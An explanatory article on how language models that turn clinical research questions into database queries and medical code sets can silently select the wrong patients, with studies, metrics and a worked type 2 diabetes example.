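# Silent Misspecification When Language Models Turn Research Questions into Formal Queries

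## How a research query can run and still be wrong

A database query is silently misspecified when it runs normally and returns a believable number of patients, but selects a different group from the one the researcher intended. The problem is older than language models. Epidemiologists have long translated phrases such as "people with type 2 diabetes" into lists of medical codes and rules, and some of those translations have been wrong without anyone noticing. A language model can now do this in seconds from a description in ordinary words. This opens health databases to people who could not have written the query themselves and may therefore be unable to check it. Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026, *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL*) observed 14 physicians using such a system. Most of them worked with health records almost every day, but few had much skill in SQL,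 the standard language for querying databases.

### Records, codes and cohorts

Researchers draw mainly on electronic health records, which hold what clinicians note during care, and on insurance claims, which hold what providers bill for. Neither is created for research. In *Defining Cohorts*, Kostka gives the example of angioedema, a sudden swelling beneath the skin. A claims database records the condition only as part of the bill for treating it. To find new attacks, a researcher may have to count only emergency room diagnoses, because the same code on a later claim may describe a follow-up visit.

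The codes come from medical vocabularies, such as the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) and SNOMED for diagnoses, RxNorm for drugs and LOINC for laboratory tests. The meaning of a code depends on its vocabulary. *Standardized Vocabularies* (Reich and Ostropolets) lists seven meanings of "1001", including a painkiller, a blood serum specimen and residential psychiatric treatment. Many vocabularies also arrange their codes in a hierarchy, in which a narrower code has every attribute of the broader code above it and at least one more. The codes below a code are called its descendants, so atrial fibrillation is a descendant of atrial arrhythmia.

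OMOP is a common table layout and vocabulary into which many hospitals and insurers convert their records, so that one query can run at all of them. OHDSI, an international research network, maintains it. According to Ostropolets, its vocabulary service carried more than 140 source vocabularies as of 2025. OMOP aims to have one standard code for each clinical meaning, and equivalent codes from other vocabularies map to that code.

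A code set is the list of codes that stands for one clinical idea. Kostka's example for heart attack includes "Myocardial infarction" and all its descendants, and excludes "Old myocardial infarction" and all of its descendants. These two entries expand to nearly a hundred standard codes. A code set alone is not enough to select patients, because it does not specify whether a single occurrence is enough or when it must have happened. A cohort definition combines code sets with rules on dates, counts, thresholds and exclusions to determine who enters the study group. Researchers call it a phenotype definition when its purpose is to identify people who have a given condition. The index date is the date on which a patient enters the group, and all time windows count from it.

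### One request, and some ways to get it wrong

Suppose a researcher asks for "adults newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes who start metformin", metformin being a common drug for the disease. A language model might write a query that does the following:

1. Collect every diagnosis record with a code for type 2 diabetes, and keep each patient's earliest.
2. Drop patients whose records begin less than 365 days before that date, since an old diagnosis can look new in a short record.
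3. Drop patients who were under 18 on that date.
4. Find the first metformin record on or after the diagnosis, and make its date the index date.

Whether step 1 is correct depends on how the query handles the hierarchy. The OMOP code for type 2 diabetes is 201826. The model might write the condition as `condition_concept_id = 201826`, which is valid SQL but matches only records with exactly that code. To include the code's descendants, the query has to use OMOP's table of ancestors and filter on `ancestor_concept_id = 201826`. Kostka's worked query for hypertension uses the same method.

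In *Hierarchy and related concepts not matching in Athena*, a question on the OHDSI forum, a user counted 13 codes directly beneath the parent, 11 of them still valid. datagodzilla's *Mastering ATLAS Cohort Definitions* (2025) lists "Type 2 diabetes mellitus without complication" as a descendant. In *Phenotype Phebruary Day 1*, a 2022 forum post, Patrick Ryan of OHDSI applied a diagnosis-based definition to six databases. In two large American claims databases, that descendant was the most common code on the day patients entered the cohort. A query for the parent alone would miss all those records. It would still return everyone whose record carries the parent code, quite possibly many thousands of people, so the loss would not be apparent from the total. It would also assign too late an entry date to some of the patients it did find, if their first diagnosis carried the narrower code and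 the broader one came months later.

Step 4 has a less obvious error. Ryan found that more than 10% of patients in one of these databases had started metformin in the year before their first recorded diagnosis. The query above doesn't check for earlier metformin use, so it would count the next refill as the start of treatment for anyone still taking the drug.

Experts make such mistakes too. The code set for type 2 diabetes in Ryan's post had 10 entries, which expanded to 362 standard codes and 2,177 codes in the source vocabularies. It excluded type 1 diabetes, but a participant in the same discussion later noticed that it still captured some type 1 codes. The ICD code E10.10, "Type 1 diabetes mellitus with ketoacidosis without coma", maps to two standard codes. One is type 1 diabetes, which the set excluded. The other is a general code for diabetic ketoacidosis, which is not specific to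 either type and which the set included as a subcategory of "Complication due to diabetes mellitus". A patient with type 1 diabetes could therefore enter a type 2 cohort through the complication code. The participant fixed this by excluding the source codes directly.

### What counts as silent misspecification

The intent is the group of patients the researcher means to select, including choices the researcher hasn't yet put into words. The specification is the formal version of that intent, written in codes and logic that a computer can run. Silent misspecification occurs when a specification runs and returns a plausible result but selects a different group from the one intended.

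One test for the last condition is to imagine that every record in the database is complete and correct. If the query would still return the wrong people, the specification is at fault. The parent-only query fails this test because it would still miss a complete and correct record containing "without complication".

A visible failure is an error that is obvious when it occurs, such as a query that will not run, a code that does not exist, or an implausibly empty result. Whether an error is visible depends partly on who or what is checking. An empty result raises no error in a standard database, as *SafeQL* (2026) points out, although many benchmarks for generated queries count it as one. A code that does not exist is obvious to anyone who looks it up, but it can go unnoticed in a list of twenty real codes because it just matches no rows.

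Errors in the data are different from misspecification. Ryan had seen databases that dropped the decimal point from laboratory values, so that a reading of 6.0 for HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, appeared as 60. A query for values above 6.5%, the threshold for diabetes, would wrongly include that patient even though its logic was sound. Ryan's definition set an upper limit of 30 to exclude such errors. A query that asks for HbA1c above 6.5 without giving a unit, however, is misspecified, because some laboratories report on another scale, where the equivalent threshold is 48. The query would include practically everyone with a reading on that scale, even if the records were perfect.

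Diagnoses can also be recorded inaccurately even when every value is well formed. A clinician may enter a code for a disease while still trying to rule it out, or a patient may have diabetes for years before anyone tests for it. A query that matches the researcher's intent can then still return the wrong set of patients.

The boundary between a recording problem and a misspecified query is not always clear. Metformin use before the first diagnosis code could be called a recording problem, since the diagnosis presumably came before the drug and was coded late. But Ryan's remedy was to change the definition so that a diabetes drug or a high HbA1c could also set the entry date, provided a diagnosis followed within 365 days. A diagnosis-only query is therefore misspecified for a researcher who knows about the delay and intends to correct for it, but correct for one who wants the date of the first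 diagnosis code.

### Why the database raises no error

Before running a query, a database checks it against the grammar of SQL, the names of its tables and columns, and the type of data in each column. A misspelled column name fails that check. The database has no record of what the researcher meant to ask, so it can't check whether the query matches that intent. *TAHOE* (Chen, Song and Li, 2026) distinguishes syntax errors, which the database engine rejects, from semantic errors, which execute but return incorrect data and can be caught only with a known correct answer or by a person who checks. In its example of a semantic error, a model answers a request for the "top product" with exactly one row when two products tie for first place.

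Medical databases often hold similar information in several places, so a query can easily run and still read the wrong column. *DexterSQL* (2026) describes a question about patients' diagnoses where the correct query reads the diagnosis column in the patient table, but the generated query reads the one in the examination table. Both columns exist, so both queries are valid. Repeated records can also make counts wrong. In an example from *SpotIt* (2025), the question calls for a count of male patients, but the examination table can list the same patient more than once, and the generated and reference queries treat the repeats differently.

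Sometimes a request allows two readings and the model picks one. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (2026) uses the term "silent choice" for an ambiguity that a model settles without telling the user, and notes that checks for wrong SQL miss it because the answer is correct under one interpretation. A silent choice becomes a silent misspecification when the researcher meant the other reading. For example, "who start metformin" could mean within a month of diagnosis or at any time afterwards. Clinical requests are often ambiguous in this way. In Lee and colleagues' study, the system had to ask for clarification after 24.8% of the questions that users composed freely, compared with 1.8% of the fully specified ones. The most common reason was uncertainty about which patients to include.

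### From intent to true cases

A research query involves four things: the intent, the specification, the patients the query returns, and the true cases, meaning the people who actually have the condition or history in question. Silent misspecification arises between the intent and the specification, while bad data and bad recording cause errors between the specification and the true cases. Swerdel, You and colleagues draw much the same distinction in *Clinical Validity*, where they separate the phenotype, which is the desired intent, from the algorithm that implements it.

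Every method of catching errors compares two points on this chain, or a point on it with some stand-in.

| Check | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Writing the intent down and having the researcher confirm it | The group in the researcher's mind with the written description |
| Scoring generated codes or logic against an expert's version | The specification with a reference standard that stands in for the intent |
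| Review of the query by a person or a language model, or a trial run on invented patients | The specification with the written description |
| Inspecting counts, ages, drugs and dates in the output | The returned patients with what clinical knowledge would predict |
| Chart review, in which a clinician reads patients' full records | The returned patients with the true cases |
| Running the query at another site | The returned patients in one database with those in another |

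A reference standard is useful only to the extent that it matches the researcher's intent. *SpotIt* gives three reasons why a generated query may disagree with the reference: the question was ambiguous and both queries are defensible, the reference is wrong, or the generated query is wrong. Chart review is also limited, because it measures all the error between the returned patients and the truth, so a researcher can't tell from a poor score whether to fix the codes or distrust the records.

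### Measuring the error

In a hypothetical example with round numbers, a database holds 1,000 adults, 100 of whom are newly diagnosed patients starting metformin. The parent-only query returns 50 people.

| | True case | Not a case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned by the query | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Left out by the query | 55 | 895 | 950 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity, the share of true cases that the query finds, is 45% (45 of 100). Specificity, the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves out, is 99.4% (895 of 900). Positive predictive value (PPV), the share of returned patients who are true cases, is 90% (45 of 50).

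Now suppose someone adds the descendants, and the query returns 100 people, 90 of them true cases. Sensitivity doubles to 90%, but PPV is still 90%. A researcher who measured only PPV would see no difference between a query that finds most of the patients and one that misses more than half. This is a problem because chart review usually supplies only PPV. Reviewers read the records of patients the query returned, and estimating sensitivity requires some way of finding those it left out.

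PPV also depends on how common the condition is. Suppose the corrected query runs unchanged on a database where only 10 in 1,000 adults are true cases, and its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. It now finds 9 of the 10 true cases but also returns 11 of the 990 other adults, so PPV falls to 45%.

None of these measures detects a wrong date. *Phenotype evaluation* (Ryan, 2022) treats index-date misclassification as a separate error, in which the right person enters the cohort on the wrong day. In the metformin example, this error can misclassify a long-term user as a new one.

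Code sets are measured by recall, the share of the reference codes that the model found, and precision, the share of the codes it returned that are in the reference. If the reference list has 20 codes and the model returns 16, of which 12 are on the list, recall is 60% and precision is 75%. Both measures weight every code equally, even though some codes apply to more patients than others. If the reference is the parent code for type 2 diabetes and its 11 valid children, a set that lacks only "Type 2 diabetes mellitus without complication" has a recall of 11 out of 12, or 92%. But in the two claims databases where Ryan found that code to be the most common point of entry, the set would miss the largest single group of diagnoses.

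## Writing down what is meant before the query is generated

Experts who use the same codes, software and written description can still select very different patients. Ostropolets, Albogami and colleagues (2023), in *Reproducible variability*, asked nine teams to rebuild one published cohort. The results give a human baseline for judging a language model that turns words into a query.

### Nine teams and one published description

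The cohort came from a 2021 paper on people with type 2 diabetes and chronic lung disease who were starting a GLP-1 drug, a newer kind of diabetes treatment. The organisers chose it partly because it described its methods so completely, with codes for both diseases, a flow chart of patient selection and a timeline. They worked with the paper's author to build a master version in ATLAS, OHDSI's tool for writing cohort definitions. The master version had one entry event and ten criteria.

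Fifty-four volunteers then spent a day building their own versions from the paper and its supplement. Every team had at least one person who knew the tools well and one epidemiologist or clinician. All the teams used the code sets from the master version, so only the logic could differ.

On average, a team matched the master version on 4 of the 10 criteria, and every team differed from it on at least four. The organisers ran all the versions on the same American claims database. The master version selected 6,196 people, while the teams' versions selected between 2,159 and 63,619. Overlap with the master cohort, measured as the number of people in both cohorts divided by the number in either, ranged from 0% to 35.4%, with a median of 9.4%. The median overlap between the teams' own cohorts was about the same, at 10.0%.

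All nine teams correctly required an age above 17 and a year of prior records. They had trouble with criteria that combined several events. One sentence in the paper required one inpatient or two outpatient encounters with both diseases in the year before the index date, and allowed either diagnoses or drug dispensing as evidence. Ostropolets and colleagues list four ways teams read it. Most readings applied the visit rule to each disease separately, but one required both diseases at the same visits. One counted a drug record by itself, while others counted it only as part of a visit. Some included the index date in the window, and others ended the window the day before.

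The master version matched none of these four readings. It required a single diabetes diagnosis, with no visit rule, and accepted a lung drug only alongside a lung diagnosis. Nobody could have worked that out from the sentence, however carefully they read it. The organisers' own summary of the cohort even swaps the numbers, giving one outpatient or two inpatient encounters. So some of what the organisers count as deviation by the teams arose because the author had never written down what was meant.

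This was one paper and one eight-hour day, so the exact figures may not carry over to other studies, but the direction is similar elsewhere. *The reliability of replications* describes 85 teams that tried to reproduce the results of a social-science study. Teams with the original code matched the study's figures to the second decimal place 76.9% of the time, compared with 48.1% for teams with only a description.

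Ostropolets and colleagues conclude that researchers should share their code and treat it as the true record of what they did. That works for a finished study, but a researcher asking for a first query has no code to share. They have to describe what they mean in words, much more specifically than in an ordinary methods section.

### What physicians leave unsaid

The user study by Lee and colleagues shows the same gap when users ask a question. In the study, 14 physicians tried two versions of a query system on a demonstration database of 100 intensive-care patients. Both versions ran on GPT-5.4. The single-turn version guessed what an ambiguous question meant and returned an answer with an explanation of its guess. The conversational version asked the user what the question meant before writing any SQL.

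Logs from the main study and two pilots, covering 21 healthcare professionals, contain 42 exchanges in which the system asked for clarification. Fifteen of these (35.7%) were about which patients to include, ten about how to calculate a measure, and eight about the unit of counting or grouping, such as patients or visits. One user asked for the patients "most recently admitted to the ICU for pneumonia" without specifying what counted as recent or whether to count back from the admission or from today. Another asked about a "prescription (administration)", although the database keeps drug orders and administered doses in separate tables. In 27 of the 42 exchanges, answering the question required knowledge of medicine or of health records. Users resolved 36 of the 42 with a single reply.

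The system requested clarification for about a quarter of freely written questions. This count excludes ambiguities that it resolved without a request, so the true share of ambiguous questions could be higher, although some of the requests may have been unnecessary.

Other evidence suggests that models tend to guess rather than decline to answer. In *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance*, Matheson, Castillo and colleagues (2026) had Claude models answer heart-registry questions from the records of 25 patients, with an instruction to decline when unsure. The models declined 1% of the time. Accuracy fell from 96% on simple questions about drugs and events to 62% on questions about when something happened, where the models still declined only 4.9% of the time. The timing category had only four questions, and the task was reading charts rather than writing queries.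 Still, guessing about timing is worrying because cohort definitions depend heavily on dates.

### Whether the trust was earned

Ten of the 14 physicians (71%) trusted the conversational results more, and the other four trusted both versions equally. After the study, Lee and colleagues checked the conversational version's answers from the open-ended phase. Of the 186 turns they could judge, 52 (28%) were wrong.

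About a third of the errors came from matching names. For example, a search for epinephrine also returned norepinephrine, and some keyword lists left out equivalent terms for the same drug or diagnosis. Other queries counted admissions when the user wanted to count patients. Some added conditions that nobody had requested, such as requiring the timestamps of drug orders and administered doses to match exactly, which excluded the vast majority of valid matches. A few used database fields incorrectly, for instance by reversing the meaning of a flag for whether a dose had been given.

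Roughly a quarter of the incorrect turns repeated a mistake from earlier in the conversation. Once the system had used a wrong cohort definition or filter, it often reused it in later queries without checking it. In several sessions, the system also lost track of a cohort it had already defined and redefined it differently.

A model can write the wrong query even when the question is fully specified. The study's predefined questions almost never needed clarification, yet the system got only 28 of 45 right (62%), compared with 106 of 141 (75%) for all other turns. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the predefined questions had answer tables to score against and the study designers judged the rest by hand. Writing down the intent removes one source of error, but the model can still mistranslate that intent into SQL.

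It is hard to say whether the conversational version deserved more trust than the single-turn one. Only the single-turn version was given a separate automated test, in which it answered 48.0% of the predefined questions correctly per attempt. The physicians' reasons for trusting the conversational version had more to do with being able to question and correct its results. One physician reported becoming more confident when the system recognised and explained a discrepancy between two of its answers in the same conversation.

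That is a sensible reason to prefer a system, but it protects only users who notice that something needs questioning. Lee and colleagues do not report how many of the 52 errors the physicians caught. More than one answer in four was wrong, so the physicians had no good reason to rely on any particular number the system gave them.

### Why a long conversation is a poor record

*From Conversation to Query Execution* (Lee, Chay and colleagues, 2025) tests clarification on a larger scale with EHR-ChatQA, a benchmark of 366 tasks in which a language model plays the user. The simulated user has full written instructions but starts with a vague question and reveals the details gradually. In 286 tasks, the user keeps adding conditions to one request. In the other 80, the user's next request depends on what the system finds. For example, if a brand-name drug is missing from the records, the user asks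 about the generic version.

The strongest model overall, OpenAI's o4-mini, averaged 81.3% on the first kind of task and 35.8% on the second, but it succeeded in all five attempts on only 57.7% of the first kind and 7.5% of the second. Much stronger models have since replaced it, so these scores are a poor guide to current systems. The pattern of failure is more useful. When a system succeeded at a task on some attempts and failed on others, three quarters of the failures were SQL errors, typically because the system had dropped an earlier condition. In one example, the user asks for patients with diabetes and then asks how many of them are over 65. When the second question is worded slightly differently, the system counts everyone over 65.

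Attempts with more exchanges also succeeded less often, even on the same task. This may be because conversations that are going badly last longer. Either way, relying on a long chat to preserve a cohort definition is risky, since the model has to gather every condition again for each new query. Real researchers may fare worse than the simulated user, whose goal is fully specified from the start.

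### Definitions that a model cannot guess

Some choices apply to every study that uses a database, so an organisation can write them down once. Software companies call such a document a semantic layer. Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026), in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, tested one on 99 questions about a retail database. Given only the list of tables and columns, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 answered between 45.5% and 50.5% of the questions correctly. With a short document of definitions added, all three scored between 67.7% and 68.7%. The differences between models were not statistically significant in either condition, so adding the document affected accuracy more than the choice of model did.

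Many of the errors the document prevented would also be easy to miss in a health database. Without it, models added up daily stock counts as if each were a new delivery, which gave totals about a thousand times too large. They also measured "last quarter" from today's date, although the data ended in 2009. With the document, models still answered around 30% of questions incorrectly. Some of these questions needed calculations that the document did not define, and others were ambiguous in ways it did not cover.

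Rumiantsau and Fokeev work for Cube, which sells semantic layers, and the document was written by an analyst who already knew the dataset. An author without that knowledge might have helped the models less. But an earlier study at the drug company GSK found an even larger effect. Painter, Chalamalasetti and colleagues (2024), in *Automating Pharmacovigilance Evidence Generation*, tested GPT-4 on 60 real requests from users of a drug-safety database. When the model had only table descriptions, an expert judged 5 of its SQL queries executable without changes. Adding a plain-language guide to the database raised that number to 47. Cutting the descriptions down to the 36 essential tables, without the guide, raised it only to 6, so the benefit came from the guide's explanations and not from having less to read. Being executable without changes is a weaker test than returning the right cases.

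The GSK guide also shows why a model can't be expected to infer the intended meaning of a term from its wording. It defines a "new case" as one that no staff member has yet accepted for processing, but an epidemiologist would use the same words for a newly diagnosed patient.

EHR-ChatQA gives its agents similar rules for hospital data. For questions about the timing of a diagnosis, they must use the patient's first one unless the user says otherwise. "Within N days" includes both end days, and prescribed and administered drugs are in separate tables. A research group could keep a page of such defaults for its own database, so each study would only need to record its own choices and any exceptions.

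### An intent statement for the running example

The request for "adults newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes who start metformin" leaves at least six such choices open.

| Open question | What depends on the answer |
|---|---|
| Does "newly diagnosed" mean the first diagnosis ever, or the first in this database? | The database shows only the second. People who joined it with long-standing diabetes can look new. |
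| Is one diagnosis code enough, or must there be two? | One code lets in people whose clinician was only ruling diabetes out. Two codes drop people with few visits. |
| How long must the patient have gone without diabetes drugs (the washout period), and which drugs count? | A short washout lets in people returning to metformin after a break. |
| How soon after diagnosis must metformin start? | With no limit, someone who tried diet and exercise for five years still qualifies. |
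| Must the patient be an adult at diagnosis or when starting metformin? | This affects people who turn 18 in between. |
| What happens to women with gestational diabetes, which arises in pregnancy? | The query could ignore that code, exclude women who are currently pregnant, or exclude anyone who has ever had it. |

The right answers depend on what the study is for. Suppose the researcher wants to know how much blood sugar falls in the first year of metformin treatment. A written intent statement might then read as follows:

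> This study measures the change in blood sugar over the first year of metformin in people for whom it is the first diabetes drug. The diagnosis date is the date of the earliest record of type 2 diabetes in the database. One record is enough, but the patient must have at least 365 days of records before it. The index date is the date of the first pharmacy dispensing of metformin on or after the diagnosis date, and it must fall no more than 90 days after diagnosis (day 90 counts). Combination pills do not count as metformin. Patients must be 18 or over on the index date. They must have had no diabetes drug dispensed, including metformin and combination pills, in the 365 days before the index date, and no other diabetes drug dispensed on the index date itself. Any record of type 1 diabetes on or before the index date excludes the patient. Pregnancy on the index date, using the attached definition,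 also excludes the patient, but past gestational diabetes does not. A gestational diabetes code does not count as type 2 diabetes. It is undecided whether an earlier code for unspecified diabetes should set the diagnosis date, and the affected patients should be counted before this is settled.

Some of these choices need a recorded reason, because a later reader might otherwise undo them. One diagnosis code is enough here because the metformin also supports the diagnosis. Requiring two codes before the index date would also remove people who start treatment on the day of their diagnosis. Women with past gestational diabetes stay in because they have a raised risk of type 2 diabetes, so excluding them would remove genuine cases. Pregnancy needs its own definition because, as Ostropolets and colleagues point out, it has a start and an end that the query must locate relative to the index date.

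A drawback of the washout is that rule 3 would exclude the patients Ryan found who had started metformin in the year before their first recorded diagnosis. A researcher who wanted to keep them could use Ryan's remedy instead. Researchers can't tell from the statement which approach is better, but they can see the choice before any SQL is written.

Each clinical phrase in the statement will later need a code set, so a phrase such as "any diabetes drug" should come with a sentence on what it covers. The name alone is too vague to audit. The numbered layout may also help the model, because models tend to write better queries from pseudo-code documents than from loose prose.

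A researcher and a model could produce such a statement in five steps:

1. The researcher describes the group in ordinary words and explains what the study is for.
2. Before writing any code, the model lists the points where two reasonable readings would select different people. *Agentic AI Framework for Hypothesis-to-Report Clinical Research* (2026) describes an agent that works from a written guide to cohort design, whose headings include the index date, inclusion and exclusion criteria, and observation windows. A checklist like this makes it harder to skip a topic.
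3. The researcher answers the questions that matter, and the database's standing defaults cover the rest.
4. The model writes out the full statement, including every default it applied, and the researcher corrects and approves it.
5. The model generates the query from the approved statement alone, without the conversation that led to it. Any later change goes into the statement first.

None of these studies tested the whole sequence. Steps 2 and 4 respond to silent guessing, and step 5 responds to the dropped conditions and inherited mistakes that both conversational studies found.

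### How much to ask

Every clarifying question takes some of the researcher's time, and people who face too many may start approving answers without reading them. Some participants in Lee and colleagues' study complained of too much clarification, and two said they would still use the single-turn version for simple questions. One pointed out that busy clinicians can't be expected to phrase every request like a database query.

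A model can ask fewer questions by first checking whether the answer would change which patients are selected. In the nine-team study, 99.9% of the people starting a GLP-1 drug were over 17, so almost any reading of the age rule would have selected the same patients. Only 7.8% met the lung disease criterion, so its exact meaning mattered far more. A model with access to the database could query both readings and ask only if the results differ for a meaningful number of patients. It should compare the patients themselves, not just the totals, because two readings can return similar numbers of largely different people.

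This shortcut works only for ambiguities that the model has detected, and a difference that is negligible in one database may be large in another. The model should therefore still list the choices it made without input from the researcher, who can then review them all at once.

Researchers often find it easier to judge a specific patient than an abstract rule. The model could describe a patient who took metformin in January, received a diabetes diagnosis in March and collected a refill in April, and prompt the researcher to decide whether that patient should count as starting the drug. A researcher who has never thought about washout periods can probably answer immediately.

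### When the intent forms late

Some choices only become clear once there are results. *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* (2026) describes a clinical team whose first selection, based on diagnosis codes, was too broad, so they narrowed it to patients seen in one department. A physician in Lee and colleagues' study said that users may not be able to ask a clear question at first and can refine it as they review the answers.

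The statement should therefore be easy to revise. *CohortFlow* (Chen, Serapio and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a structured specification and changes only the part that the user corrects. In a test with a small model on 100 scenarios containing 126 corrections, the system scored 77.0% on a combined measure of precision and recall for the individual requirements. Having the model rewrite the whole specification each time scored 76.4%, and the difference was not statistically significant. The clearer benefit was that corrections to a finished specification took 64.8% less time. Both scores may be too low because the scoring required exact wording in many places, but a researcher should still reread the full statement after a correction.

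Researchers who revise the cohort definition after seeing the study's main result may settle on whichever definition gives the answer they hoped for. They can reduce this risk by using patient counts, ages and drug histories to make revisions before they see the outcome. In the example, the researcher could decide how to handle unspecified diabetes codes after seeing how many patients they affect, but before seeing anyone's blood sugar on metformin. The researcher should record each change in the statement, with its date and reason, so that readers can tell whether it was made before or after seeing the data.

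## Generating the code set: missing, extra and invented codes

The intent statement for the running example needs code sets for type 2 diabetes, type 1 diabetes, metformin, diabetes drugs in general and pregnancy. A language model that writes such a set can leave out codes that belong, include codes that don't, or invent codes. Missing codes are probably more common than invented ones and certainly harder to notice, but invented codes get the most attention.

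### How visible each error is

A program can catch invented codes by looking up each of the model's codes in the vocabulary. It should also compare each code's official name with the name the model gave. In *AI-Assisted Expert Computable Operation Definition (CODef) Development for Real-World Research*, AI helped an expert map laboratory tests to 33 LOINC terms. One term had the correct test name but an invented code, so a person who read only the names would have approved it.

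An extra code is real, so it passes the lookup, and someone has to read its name and decide whether it fits the intent. This is quick for 20 codes and tedious for several hundred. In *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery*, a test on reports of brain-tumour operations, GPT-5 misused real codes about as often as it invented them, so a lookup would have caught only about half of those errors.

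Every code on the list can be correct while another is missing, so checking the listed codes isn't enough and the reviewer has to think of what isn't there.

*Employing General-Purpose and Biomedical Large Language Models with Advanced Prompt Engineering* (Zhang, Heckmann and colleagues, 2026) compared codes from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 with those in published drug-study protocols. Here too, most errors were omissions (268 of 364, or 73.6%), and only 5 (1.4%) were malformed or non-existent codes. The models were given the study's title and their own earlier answers but not the protocol, so some of the omissions may reflect a different but reasonable definition.

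Another 62 of the errors were mismatches between numbering systems. The models gave SNOMED and RxNorm codes, but the protocols used OMOP's own identifiers for the same concepts. For example, the SNOMED code for type 2 diabetes is 44054006, while the OMOP identifier is 201826. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a difference in convention, which is fair when scoring a model's medical knowledge. In a query it would still be an error, because a SNOMED code in OMOP's `condition_concept_id` column will usually match nothing.

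### Recalling codes from memory

The text that models learn from mentions "type 2 diabetes" far more often than its SNOMED code, 44054006. The digits of a SNOMED code have no clinical meaning, so a model can't infer an unfamiliar code from related ones. ICD codes are somewhat easier because they follow a pattern (the ICD-10 codes for type 2 diabetes all begin with E11) and appear in many more documents. Vocabularies also change, so a code that a model learned correctly may since have been retired. *Large language models as medical code selectors* cites earlier work by Lee and Lindsey, who found that models represent codes too crudely to distinguish real ones from fakes.

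Early tests found this kind of recall unreliable. Tekumalla and Banda (2024), in *Towards automated phenotype definition extraction using large language models*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for the codes in ten expert-written phenotype definitions. On average, 51% of GPT-4's codes matched the expert definition, compared with 28% for GPT-3.5. They also report that 32% of GPT-4's codes and 38% of GPT-3.5's were invented, and that the models invented more codes for conditions with a smaller literature.

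The overlap figure divides by the number of codes the model produced, so it measures precision and shows little about which codes were missing. The count of invented codes may be too high, since one of the printed examples, Z91.010, is a real code for peanut allergy in the American version of ICD-10.

*Retrieve, Then Classify* (Mukherjee, Shu and colleagues, April 2026) introduced a much larger test, a benchmark called RASC. It contains 11,803 public code sets from the Value Set Authority Center, an American library of code sets used in quality measurement and research. The median set has 9 codes, but 5% of the sets have more than 312. Mukherjee and colleagues gave GPT-4o the title of each code set in the test data and the vocabularies it could use, and told it not to invent codes.

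GPT-4o reached an average recall of 0.100 and an average precision of 0.169. In other words, it found a tenth of the reference codes in an average set, and about five in six of the codes it returned were not in the reference. Its average F1 was 0.105. F1 combines the two measures into one score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. A code set with perfect precision but a recall of 0.10 has an F1 of only 0.18. RASC calculates F1 for each code set and then averages the results, so the published F1 can't be calculated from the average precision and recall.

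Performance depended heavily on the type and size of the code set. F1 was 0.277 for sets that the benchmark labels as diagnoses and 0.236 for procedures, but only 0.003 for medications, which often require long lists of RxNorm codes. F1 was 0.164 for sets with one to five codes and 0.014 for those with more than 150.

### How much of the failure is real

The RASC study reports that 48.6% of GPT-4o's codes were "hallucinations". The abstract describes these codes as absent from the Value Set Authority Center, but according to the methods section, the study compared them with the codes in the test corpus. A real code that appeared in none of the test sets would therefore count as invented. Clinical vocabularies contain hundreds of thousands of codes, so there could be many such cases. The 48.6% is best read as an upper limit on the share of codes that GPT-4o invented.

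The benchmark also counts any difference from the reference as an error, although 80.4% of the code sets have no written description. A set titled "Diabetes" might include gestational diabetes at one organisation and exclude it at another. A model given only the title cannot determine which definition applies, so its code set may differ from the reference and still match a researcher's intent.

The results for large sets were also affected by a limit on answer length. Mukherjee and colleagues capped each answer at 4,096 tokens, the word fragments in which models produce text, and each entry had to include a code, a vocabulary and a name. At perhaps 40 tokens per entry, an answer would reach the cap after about 100 codes, so GPT-4o could not have completed the largest sets even with perfect recall.

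These limitations don't explain GPT-4o's poor results. The cap doesn't affect a set of five codes, and GPT-4o did badly on those too. Missing descriptions also can't explain why it did so much better with a list of candidates, where it could often identify relevant codes that it couldn't produce from memory. On 95 code sets with no more than 50 codes each, its recall was 0.086 from memory and 0.456 with a list, and its precision rose from 0.131 to 0.284.

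### Choosing from a list of real codes

This approach, known as retrieve-then-select, first collects candidate codes from a trusted source and then has a model decide which ones belong. In June 2026 Mukherjee (2026), in *RASC+*, tested a version with a much larger list of candidates and GPT-5 as the selector. It works as follows:

1. **Find similar code sets.** An embedding model converts each title into a list of numbers, so that titles with similar meanings get similar numbers. The system takes the 15 existing sets whose titles are closest to the new one and pools their codes.
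2. **Add nearby codes.** For ICD codes, the system adds children and siblings from the hierarchy. For RxNorm it follows links between related drugs, and for SNOMED it adds codes with similar names. It adds no more than three codes for each starting code and 60 for each vocabulary.
3. **Search the code names directly.** A keyword search adds the ten best matches in each of the three vocabularies, along with some of their neighbours. This helps when no existing set has a similar title.
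4. **Select.** GPT-5 receives the title, any description and the candidates, and returns the list numbers of those that belong. It can't add a code of its own.

The average candidate list had 791 codes and a recall of 0.730, up from 0.553 with the original RASC method. Only about 6% of the candidates belonged in the code set, so the selector mostly had to reject codes.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
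|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o from memory | 0.169 | 0.100 | 0.105 |
| Original candidates, small trained classifier | 0.272 | 0.483 | 0.298 |
| Larger candidate list, same classifier | 0.269 | 0.499 | 0.287 |
| Larger candidate list, GPT-5 | 0.625 | 0.613 | 0.549 |

The last two rows use the same candidates, so the difference between them comes from the selector. The classifier was at some disadvantage because Mukherjee did not retrain or adjust it for the longer list. Mukherjee did not test GPT-5 from memory alone, so the table can't show how much it would have gained over GPT-4o in that setting.

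### Why the candidate list sets a ceiling

The selector can only choose from the candidate codes it receives, and no later step can add one that is missing. In an average set, 27 of every 100 reference codes never reached GPT-5, which then rejected about 12 of the remaining 73, leaving 61. Roughly 70% of the missing codes were therefore lost before GPT-5 read anything. A better selector could recover at most the 12 that GPT-5 rejected.

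The upper limit on recall is also lower for unfamiliar material. Mukherjee excluded all of two publishers' code sets from the collection the system searched. Candidate recall was 0.655 for those publishers and 0.852 for the others. Recall will probably be closer to the lower figure when a researcher defines an unusual condition, or a common one in an unusual way.

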